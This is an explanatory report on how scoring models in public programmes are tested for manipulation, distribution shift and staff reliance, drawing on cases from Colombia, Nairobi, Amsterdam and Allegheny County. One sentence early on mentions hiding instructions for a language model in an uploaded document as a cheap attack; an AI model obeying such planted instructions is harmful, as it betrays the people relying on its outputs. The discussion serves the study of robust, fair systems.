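Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subsidy is worth 300 to any family that scores 47 or less. The Rojas and Díaz families both have a true score of 50. The Rojas family has no television, and the adults finished school. The Díaz family has a television, and the adults never went to school. One test lets each field change by up to 10% of its range, and the other allows any change that costs less than the subsidy.

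| | Rojas family | Díaz family |
|---|---|---|
| Possible change | Forge certificates to show one year less of school | Leave the television with a neighbour |
| Size of change, as a share of the field's range | 6% | 100% |
| Cost to the family | 400 | 20 |
| Score afterwards | 47 | 47 |
| Result with the 10% limit | Wrongly qualifies | Stays out |
| Result with the cost limit | Stays out | Wrongly qualifies |

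The test with the 10% limit is wrong about both families. It counts a forgery that nobody would pay for. It also misses a trick that costs almost nothing, because a yes-or-no field can only change by its full range, which exceeds the limit. Some attacks, such as hiding instructions for a language model in an uploaded document, are nearly free however much of the record they change.

The cost limit also depends on what the score is used for. If the subsidy rose to 500, the forgery would also be worth it, even though the formula stayed the same. After 2002, Colombia used the score for housing improvements, food for the elderly and education subsidies as well as health insurance, which made a low score more valuable. A robustness figure measured before such a change would be out of date.

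An office can also raise the cost of lying. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the lever missing from the standard theory. If the Díaz family faced a 25% chance of a home visit and a fine of 1,200, hiding the television would cost them 320 on average, more than the subsidy is worth.

The person who weighs the gain against the cost may be an official. Camacho and Conover model a mayor who decides what share $p$ of the people above the cutoff should get a lower score:

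$$
p = \frac{\psi\,\phi\,R\,b\,[1-F(s_0)]}{c}
$$

Here $R$ is what winning the next election is worth to the mayor, $b$ is what a lower score is worth to a voter, $1-F(s_0)$ is the share of people above the cutoff, and $c$ reflects the cost of cheating. Both $\psi$ and $\phi$ are larger when a favour is more likely to swing votes and the election. On this account, the pamphlet led to more cheating because it lowered $c$.

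The findings on elections fit the model. In the six months before a mayoral election, the break at 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger in places where the previous race had been about 18 percentage points closer. At other times, close races made no difference. The break was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, which would make cheating riskier, but Camacho and Conover call that evidence only suggestive.

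### False reports and real changes

The Jury in the game by Hardt and colleagues wants to classify people by their original records, so it treats every change as gaming. This is reasonable when people lie. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Indonesia in which a new census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. A student who studies for an exam also changes the data to get a better result, but the higher mark is correct because the student knows more afterwards.

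People can change their scores by changing their behavior, even when their circumstances stay the same. If a lender's app treats frequent callers as high earners, a borrower can make more calls and look richer without earning more. The phone records would be accurate, so a tester who only checks whether records are true would accept the change as honest. A better test is whether the change affects what the score is meant to measure, such as need or the ability to repay.

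A real change can also leave people worse off. Because SISBEN counted utilities, a family close to the cutoff had a reason to put off getting a water connection. That wouldn't be fraud, and the score would be accurate, but the family would go without the connection for longer because of the programme.

### Measuring costs in Nairobi

A test can account for the costs of manipulation only if someone has measured them. Björkegren and colleagues measured them in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, reported most fully in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They modelled the experiment on apps that decide how much to lend based on how applicants use their phones. These apps attract fraud. For example, one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and then took $30,000 in a day.

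Financial regulations stopped the team from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, and each week it offered every participant a randomly chosen deal. In some weeks, the payment didn't depend on behaviour, which let the team see how people normally used their phones. In others, it depended on one behaviour, so a participant might earn 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every call received. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, say, high earners.

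The weeks that paid for one behaviour revealed the costs. Björkegren and colleagues assume that each further change is harder than the last, so that changing a behaviour by $d$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$. A person who earns $\beta$ for each unit of change gains $\beta d - \tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, which is largest when

$$
d = \frac{\beta}{c}
$$

The team chose $\beta$ and observed $d$, so they could solve for the cost $c$, which was higher when people responded less to a payment. Payments affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. Individual estimates were often imprecise, but behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula predicts, except that people reacted less to deductions.

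An ordinary scoring rule uses the weights that best predict income from normal behaviour $x$. The cost-aware rule uses the weights that best predict it from $x + \beta/c$, the behaviour that the weights themselves would encourage. The two rules for guessing income came out as follows:

| Behaviour | Cost $c$ | Change for 1 cent each | Ordinary rule, cents per action | Cost-aware rule, cents per action |
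|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10pm | 0.057 | 18 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

High earners sent fewer texts, so the ordinary rule deducts money for each one. A typical participant who knew this would send about 11 fewer texts a week, according to the formula (0.395 divided by 0.035). The cost-aware rule puts less weight on texts and keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to fake.

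Manipulation does the most damage when some people are better at it than others. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the rule could add back a fixed amount and be as accurate as before. But participants at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, so the same number of texts could come from a high earner or from someone good at imitating one.

### Secret and disclosed rules

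In the last stage, the team randomly assigned participants to an ordinary or a cost-aware rule. Some knew only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed what they would earn for different behaviour. The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid with perfect information, across all the traits it tried to guess. (It is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.)

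| | Ordinary rule | Cost-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no incentive to change it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing the secret ordinary rule with a disclosed cost-aware one raised error by only 9.3%. When both rules were secret, the difference in their error was small enough to be due to chance.

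Most accuracy tests cover only normal behaviour. A developer who relied on such a test would have picked the ordinary rule, which had the larger error once people knew how it worked.

In the experiment, phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, and the errors were about as large as the average payment, so neither rule predicted income well. For income alone, the cost-aware rule's advantage under disclosure could be due to chance. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix that they chose traits for which the two rules differed enough to compare, and that these may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. The advantage might be smaller for a typical trait. Participants were allowed to game the app, so the measured costs include effort but not fear of getting caught.

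Using the costs, Björkegren and colleagues correctly predicted that the cost-aware rule would have a smaller error than the disclosed ordinary rule, but they overestimated the difference. They predicted an error of $4.02 for the cost-aware rule, close to the actual $4.13, and $7.78 for the ordinary rule, far above the actual $4.64.

Few public offices could run an experiment like this, so the team also asked 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, a rule based on them would have cut the predicted error for a disclosed income rule from $3.88 to $3.64, nearly as low as the $3.59 with measured costs. The guesses made no real difference for a rule that predicted intelligence. A few experienced caseworkers might well do better, since they know which documents people forge.

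Many companies instead keep the rule secret and retrain the model when its accuracy drops. In a simulation that the team designed to show how this can fail, the retrained rule alternated between two bad versions. Each fitted the latest data well, with a squared error below 2, but its error in use exceeded 1,000 once people adapted to it. The cost-aware rule's error in use was about 7.

For its second census of the poor, which began in 2003, Colombia's government wrote a new questionnaire, kept the formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities. Camacho and Conover note that other researchers have since documented individuals manipulating that census too.

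### Should tests copy real attackers?

Most attacks in robustness research look nothing like a family hiding a television. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, makes this complaint in its title. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not find anyone who had used gradients to attack a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar complaint, arguing that intruders can't see a deployed model's gradients and that defences against such attacks take a lot of resources for little benefit.

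Reports of attacks on real systems can also mislead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to carry out the same attacks maliciously. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of where those rules would apply, preferably a real situation but possibly a future threat.

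Defenders of worst-case tests reply that a defence must also withstand attacks nobody has developed yet, as Athalye and colleagues put it. Attackers without gradients may reach the same result more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that they would try random changes and keep the best ones, so a test with gradients would still be a fair guide. This is plausible for software an attacker can query thousands of times, but much less so for a benefit claim a family makes once a year.

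The Colombian case supports both sides. Nobody there needed to compute a gradient, and the changes were far larger than a standard worst-case test allows. But a tester in 1996 who copied only the cheating seen so far would have focused on the timing of interviews and missed the break in scores at 47, which hadn't appeared yet. The tester would have done better to assume that the formula would become known, list everyone who could alter a record, including the office's own staff, and estimate how hard each change would be for them.

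Preparing for a leak of the formula need not reduce accuracy much. In Nairobi, the cost-aware rule's error was 2% higher than the ordinary rule's when people had no reason to change their behaviour, and 11% lower once they knew the formula.

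## Amsterdam's welfare model: failure without an attacker

In Colombia, the poverty score went wrong because people changed the answers. Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, failed in 2023 without any sign that applicants had tried to manipulate its scores. The city had tested the model before launch and corrected a bias it found. When the model began scoring live applications, it flagged too many people and showed a different bias.

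The failure is unusually well documented because the city let outsiders examine the model. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, obtained the code and worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. The staff couldn't reproduce some of the city's earlier results exactly, so small differences between figures may not mean much.

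### How the model chose applications

A caseworker reads every welfare application in Amsterdam and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review). The city wanted a model to take over the first screening so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since applicants have to repay any benefit they weren't entitled to.

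Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up separate contributions from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked the flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register.

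The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. VeriPol's police reports may have had the same weakness.

### The safeguards and the clients' objections

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and trained staff not to trust the scores too much.

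The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the model. City employees first presented the plan in autumn 2021. After the council's criticism, they reduced the number of features and removed age, but the council stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the model disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design, which is accurate but incomplete.

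### A bias found and corrected

Before launch, the city ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports gives a fuller breakdown of the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

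| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse on that measure, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the measure in the last row, because flags on them were more often mistaken.

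The developers corrected the bias by reweighting the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases are investigation-worthy. Giving each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 and each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 makes both groups count as 50. The remaining 40 non-Western cases get a weight of 1.25 and the remaining 60 Western cases get 0.83, so both of these groups also count as 50. The model then no longer learns that one group has more investigation-worthy cases.

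After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

### The live pilot

Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model in mid-2023. (The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, Lighthouse Reports from June to August.) The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and its flags were barely more likely than the caseworkers' to lead to a justified investigation. The groups that bore more of the wrong flags also changed:

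| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, before launch | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women (22% more likely than men) |

With so few applications, chance could explain some of this. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the numbers would be about 293 women and 240 men, and chance would produce such a gap in less than one in a hundred pilots.

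The pattern in the pilot matches the caseworkers' pattern, possibly because city employees decided which flags were wrong in both cases. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, more flags on Dutch applicants would count as mistakes, whether a caseworker or the model had raised them. This is conjecture, and Lighthouse Reports also finds the reversal hard to explain.

The accounts conflict on how the city compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the manual screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register fits the second account better, since it describes staff checking the model's flags and sometimes referring unflagged applications themselves. If the second account is right, the claim that the model was "no better than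 caseworkers" relies on caseworkers' results from another period.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later explained that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the project ended in autumn 2024, but its own methodology contradicts this.) The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

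Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, although the city had found in its own analysis that their choices were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept. His complaint is fair because the city had stopped the model for a similar bias, although the model was also sending more people to investigators.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

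Smart Check was trained on data from one group of people and then scored a different group. This kind of shift can take several forms, and a test that detects one may miss the others.

| What differs | Invented example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants | A large employer closes, and many homeowners apply for the first time | A comparison of old and new applications, even before anyone knows the outcomes |
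| The link between features and outcome | A second address used to signal an error, but a rule change makes it harmless | Outcomes of recent applications |
| The labels, because officials chose whom to investigate | Caseworkers rarely investigated couples, so the couples' errors are missing | Checks on a random sample that includes unflagged applications |

Researchers call the last problem selective labels. If caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications and half of those turn out to need investigation, the office knows of 35. Nobody has checked the other 930, so the true total could be 35 or 300. The Participation Council's figure of 3% may likewise count only the fraud that officials found. From its files, the office can estimate $P(y \mid x, \text{investigated})$, the chance of outcome $y$ for an investigated person with features $x$, but it needs $P(y \mid x)$ for everyone who applies,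 which adding more past investigations doesn't provide.

Smart Check had this problem from the start, because it was trained on data about people officials had already selected, but then scored everyone. The mix of applicants may also have changed, since the pre-launch applications dated from the pandemic.

### Which tests could have given a warning

Attacks on the inputs would not have revealed any of the pilot's failures. A tester could have measured how far an applicant could lower the score by understating assets, and the result would have been useful to the city. But the model flagged the wrong people without anyone altering a record. Random changes to the inputs would have shown how many applicants scored close to 0.56, but not whether 0.56 was a sensible cutoff.

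The excess of flags was the easiest failure to foresee. The first model's rates imply that about 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch cases used to calculate them were investigation-worthy. If the same error rates held in a population where only 7% were investigation-worthy, the model would flag 27% of Dutch and 45% of non-Dutch applicants, and about nine in ten flags would be wrong. This probably overstates the problem, because ordinary applicants look less suspicious than people whom caseworkers have already singled out. The city could also have checked directly by running the final model on a recent month of applications and counting the flags, without investigating anyone. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff would easily have fixed the excess.

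Testing the correction on data from another period or district might have exposed the reversed bias. The developers had chosen the correction to suit one set of cases. They could have fitted it on some districts and tested it on others, but they would have needed outcomes for everyone the corrected model flagged. The experts had reinvestigated only applications that the first model flagged, so they would not have reinvestigated anyone whom only the corrected model flagged.

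Lighthouse Reports found, without needing new data, that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents than applicants without children, and that reweighting by nationality had widened the gap. The city told the journalists that it hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that the reweighting could leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

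Some effects appear only in a live pilot, such as how staff react to a flag and which unflagged cases they refer anyway. But most of what went wrong in Amsterdam could have been found in a silent trial, in which the model scores applications while caseworkers work as usual. Investigators would check random samples of the applications flagged by both the model and the caseworkers, by only one of them, and by neither. This would compare the model with caseworkers on the same people and uncover errors that both missed. It would also mean investigating some people whom nobody suspected, though the pre-launch test had shown that the city could do this without consequences for them.

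There is still little published evidence from working systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system based on five years of real decisions, notes that there are few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector models.

### Accuracy inside and outside the original population

An office that can't run a trial may want to know how much accuracy a model usually loses on new people. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) measured this for 19 types of model on 15 prediction tasks, each with a different population left out of training. In one task, models train on US survey respondents outside the South to predict who votes. Testers then compare the models' accuracy on Southerners with their accuracy on other respondents from the training regions.

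Models that were more accurate inside the original population also tended to be more accurate outside it, with a correlation of 0.81. No type of model, including those designed to withstand shift, consistently beat the standard ones. Accuracy inside the population, together with the change in how common each outcome was, explained 99% of the variation in accuracy outside it. Much of that 99% presumably reflects some tasks being harder than others, so the figure is less useful for predicting which of two models for the same task will hold up better.

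The second factor is the worrying one for Amsterdam. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but the share among ordinary applicants was probably far smaller. In the benchmark, larger changes of this kind came with larger losses, and methods designed to correct for them didn't help.

The pattern also holds for pre-trained tabular foundation models. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine on three of the benchmark's tasks. Reported losses ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 in ROC AUC, and were largest when models predicted high blood lead levels for children in a different poverty bracket. Pre-training on real data raised performance but didn't reduce the losses. Some losses are too small to trust. The loan repayment task had only 278 test cases from the original population,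 so its margin of error is roughly 0.06 either way.

*TabMF* (2026) measures a distance between datasets. Across nine of the benchmark's tasks, the ranking by distance closely matched the ranking by lost accuracy (a correlation of 0.933). Nine tasks are few, but a measure like this could give an office early warning of a harmful shift if the office can calculate it before outcomes are known.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) separates harmful shifts from benign ones on 14 datasets, including one split at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured accuracy is likely to be from the true one. With $n$ independent cases and 95% confidence, the margin is

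$$
\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}
$$

For 1,600 applications, this is 3.4 percentage points, so chance could explain a drop of two points but could not reasonably explain a drop of ten. The calculation requires outcomes for all 1,600 applications or for a random sample of them, and Amsterdam's procedure provided neither.

### Does adversarial accuracy predict performance under natural shift?

Adversarial accuracy can guarantee a minimum accuracy under one kind of natural shift. If every applicant's declared rent rises by 3% and the test allowed changes of up to 5%, each new record is an allowed version of an old one. Accuracy on the new records then can't fall below the true adversarial accuracy on the old ones, as long as the right answers stay the same.

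For other shifts, the evidence from tabular data is indirect and mostly discouraging. TableShift found a correlation of 0.81 between ordinary accuracy within a population and accuracy outside it. On the Lending Club loans, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy under attack among models developed without adversarial training. Together, these results suggest, but don't prove, that adversarial accuracy is a weak guide to accuracy under natural shift. The two studies used different data, and the two correlations are compatible with a correlation between accuracy under attack and accuracy outside the population of anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.70. Adversarial training also lowered TabTransformer's accuracy over all loans, so the trend in TableShift would predict worse results on a new population.

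Taori and colleagues (2020) compared 204 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, often carried over little or not at all to naturally different photographs. Training on larger and more varied data helped most. But Salman and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that adversarially trained classifiers often did better than ordinary ones after retraining for a new task. Retraining requires labelled examples from the new task, though, and a welfare office whose applicants have just changed doesn't have them yet.

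The shift in Smart Check's inputs was also much larger than a 3% rise in rent. Most of the people it scored in 2023 were applicants whom a caseworker would never have sent to an investigator, rather than slightly altered versions of the 3,400 people in its training data.

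## Allegheny County: wrong scores and the staff who saw them

Amsterdam's model misjudged people whose records were accurate, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave a child-welfare model the wrong records during its first year. As a result, staff saw wrong risk scores while deciding about real families. Creating this situation on purpose would have been unethical, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used it as a natural experiment to find out whether staff would follow the wrong scores.

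### What the screeners saw

Call screeners at the county's hotline decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse but lets staff decide whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score based on hundreds of fields from county records, including those on past welfare cases, criminal justice and mental health.

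The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home, and the other estimated the chance of another call about the child. Each estimate became a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score for any child on the call. A removal score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory" flag, but the screener could still close the call without an investigation if a supervisor approved.

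Only the screeners and their supervisors could catch a wrong score. Screeners had the caller's account and could look up the records themselves, but the tool didn't show which fields had raised the score. The social worker who later investigated never saw the score. Families and their lawyers can't dispute a wrong score because, according to Fortune (2023), they aren't allowed to know it.

### A feed that returned zeros

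The tool queried the county's databases during each call, and some queries wrongly returned 0. A family with three earlier reports could reach the model as a family with none. The researchers later recalculated the scores from the stored records and compared them with the scores on screen. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a fuller version of the study, give the results for 10,946 calls:

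| Score on screen | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53.3% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22.5% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24.2% |

Most of the score errors were small, and only 10% exceeded five points. But of the 2,849 calls that should have had a flag, 1,958 (69%) didn't, and 41 other calls had one by mistake. In 223 calls, the flag was missing even though the score on screen was correct. For example, if a child scored 18 for removal and 19 for another call, and the fault cut the removal score to 12, the screener would still see 19 but no flag.

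The recalculated scores are an imperfect standard because records change after a call, for example when a different adult becomes the alleged perpetrator. The researchers think this mattered less than the zeros. Separately, the tool showed newborns' scores as 0 for the first four months.

A tester could imitate this fault by setting all the fields from one source to zero, such as every criminal justice field, and counting how many calls lose their flag. Small random changes to the inputs would have imitated it poorly, because the fault could wipe out several fields at once. To catch such a fault in live use, an office can save the inputs the model received, recalculate them overnight and compare the two sets. Simply counting zeros would also help. If 60% of families in the training data had an earlier report and only 10% of this week's families do, somebody should check the data feed.

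### How often staff followed the scores

If screeners had simply obeyed the score, they would have investigated calls with the same score at the same rate, whether it was right or wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found otherwise:

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| A score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
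| Any mandatory flag | 66% |
| A mandatory flag shown by mistake | 57% |

The investigations suggest that the screeners had good reasons. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case in more than half of those with an underestimated score, but in only 15% of the others. The scores can't have influenced the investigators, who hadn't seen them.

Staff clearly used other information. It doesn't follow that the wrong scores did no harm. For a given set of calls, the effect of the fault is

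$$
P(\text{investigate} \mid \text{right score shown}) - P(\text{investigate} \mid \text{wrong score shown})
$$

and each call had only one score on screen. The fault also didn't strike at random. A false zero changes nothing for a family with an empty file, so the calls with underestimated scores probably involved families with long histories, which screeners could look up.

The 2022 analysis compares calls with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. These calls were probably riskier in ways that even the correct score missed, since a falsely low score is unlikely to have made staff more worried. Staff might have investigated even more of them if they had seen the correct score.

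The evidence on false alarms is weaker and less favorable. The drop from 66% to 57% suggests that staff recognized some mistaken flags, but with about 41 such calls the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way. In the 2022 analysis, calls with a mistaken flag had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated as similar calls without one, and those investigations led to services less often. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard for ruling out chance, but they still took both as a hint that the flag led staff to open some needless investigations.

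The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people hired since may be less used to reading the raw records. The study also has no outcomes for children whose calls staff closed. Its two versions differ on the overall share of calls investigated after the tool arrived (about 45% versus 57%), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

### When people do follow wrong advice

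The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to miss a problem the system didn't flag (an error of omission) or to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore advice that would have helped.

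In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice. In 29, they corrected a wrong judgement after seeing correct advice. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so when it was wrong, the experts must have given up a correct judgement more than 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

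*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with West Point cadets. The public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice.

The effect can be far larger. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers got 79.7% right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps are alarming, even though part of each comes from correct suggestions improving accuracy.

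These radiologists differ from the experts in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which found weak or no evidence of automation bias when experts did a task from their own work. This may be because the AI suggested the same rating the radiologists had to write down. Allegheny's score estimated what might happen to a child over the following months, so a screener still had to work out what it meant for the call.

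### Testing the decision as well as the score

A model's robustness and the robustness of the decisions made with it can point in opposite directions. Here are two imaginary offices that each handle 1,000 calls with a faulty feed:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations the fault flips | 200 | 50 |
| Flips that staff correct | 180 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 20 | 45 |

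Office B would do better on a robustness test of the model alone, even though it makes more than twice as many wrong decisions. A stable score can also lead to harm. Suppose a teacher reports that a child keeps coming to school hungry, and the family is new to the county. The score might stay at 3 whatever small changes a tester makes. If the screener trusts the 3 and closes the call, the child gets no help.

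In Allegheny, the racial gap in investigations was smaller under screeners' decisions than it would have been under the tool's scores alone. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that a county that investigated only the highest-scoring calls would have investigated 66% of those involving a Black child and 51% of the rest. Screeners using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, respectively. An audit of the model alone would have found a gap of 15 points, but the gap in actual decisions was nine points, the same as before the county adopted the tool.

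To test the whole process, an office could give screeners closed cases with the original call notes and records. It would randomly assign each case to appear with the correct score, an altered score or no score, and have different screeners judge each version. The office would record:

- the final decision, including the supervisor's
- the time taken and the records opened
- each override, its direction, and whether it corrected an error or introduced one

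Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the Allegheny study, because the altered scores would no longer cluster on riskier families. The office would need roughly 450 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 66% and 57%. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that screeners may behave differently when no child is at risk, so an office should also log overrides in live use. A sudden rise in investigations of low-scoring calls could reveal a broken data feed whose errors each screener had been quietly correcting. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a randomized trial could measure how many errors that oversight catches.

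Two randomised trials of similar tools in Colorado, described in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), have already done parts of this. One estimated that the tool cut the time per referral by about 5%. Both tested the effect of making a score available, so they don't show what staff do when a score is wrong.

Staff may also ignore some of the changes that a robustness test counts. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the tool. A fault that moves a score from 9 to 12 might therefore matter much less there than one that moves it from 16 to 19.

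Before-and-after figures need a comparison group to show a tool's effect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by 20% after the county introduced the tool. That share also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, which staff must investigate whatever the score, so the tool probably caused little of the drop.

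### New defaults and old complaints

The county introduced a second version in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). Later versions predict only whether a child will be removed from home, because a high score for repeat calls could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

The rules for using the score have changed more. By April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 put the call under a "high-risk protocol", and the screener saw that label instead of a number. A score of 12 or less, with every child aged seven or over, put the call under a "low-risk protocol". The software preselected an investigation for high-risk calls and no investigation for low-risk calls. Supervisors can override either default, and the county reports that they regularly do.

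A feed that returned zeros could do more damage under these rules. In 2016, a falsely low score left the screener free to investigate, but now it can make closing the call the preselected option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that some screeners told researchers they felt pressed to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Staff also improvised a robustness test by rerunning the tool with slightly different data to work out how it behaved. De-Arteaga and colleagues' reassuring results predate these defaults and may no longer hold.

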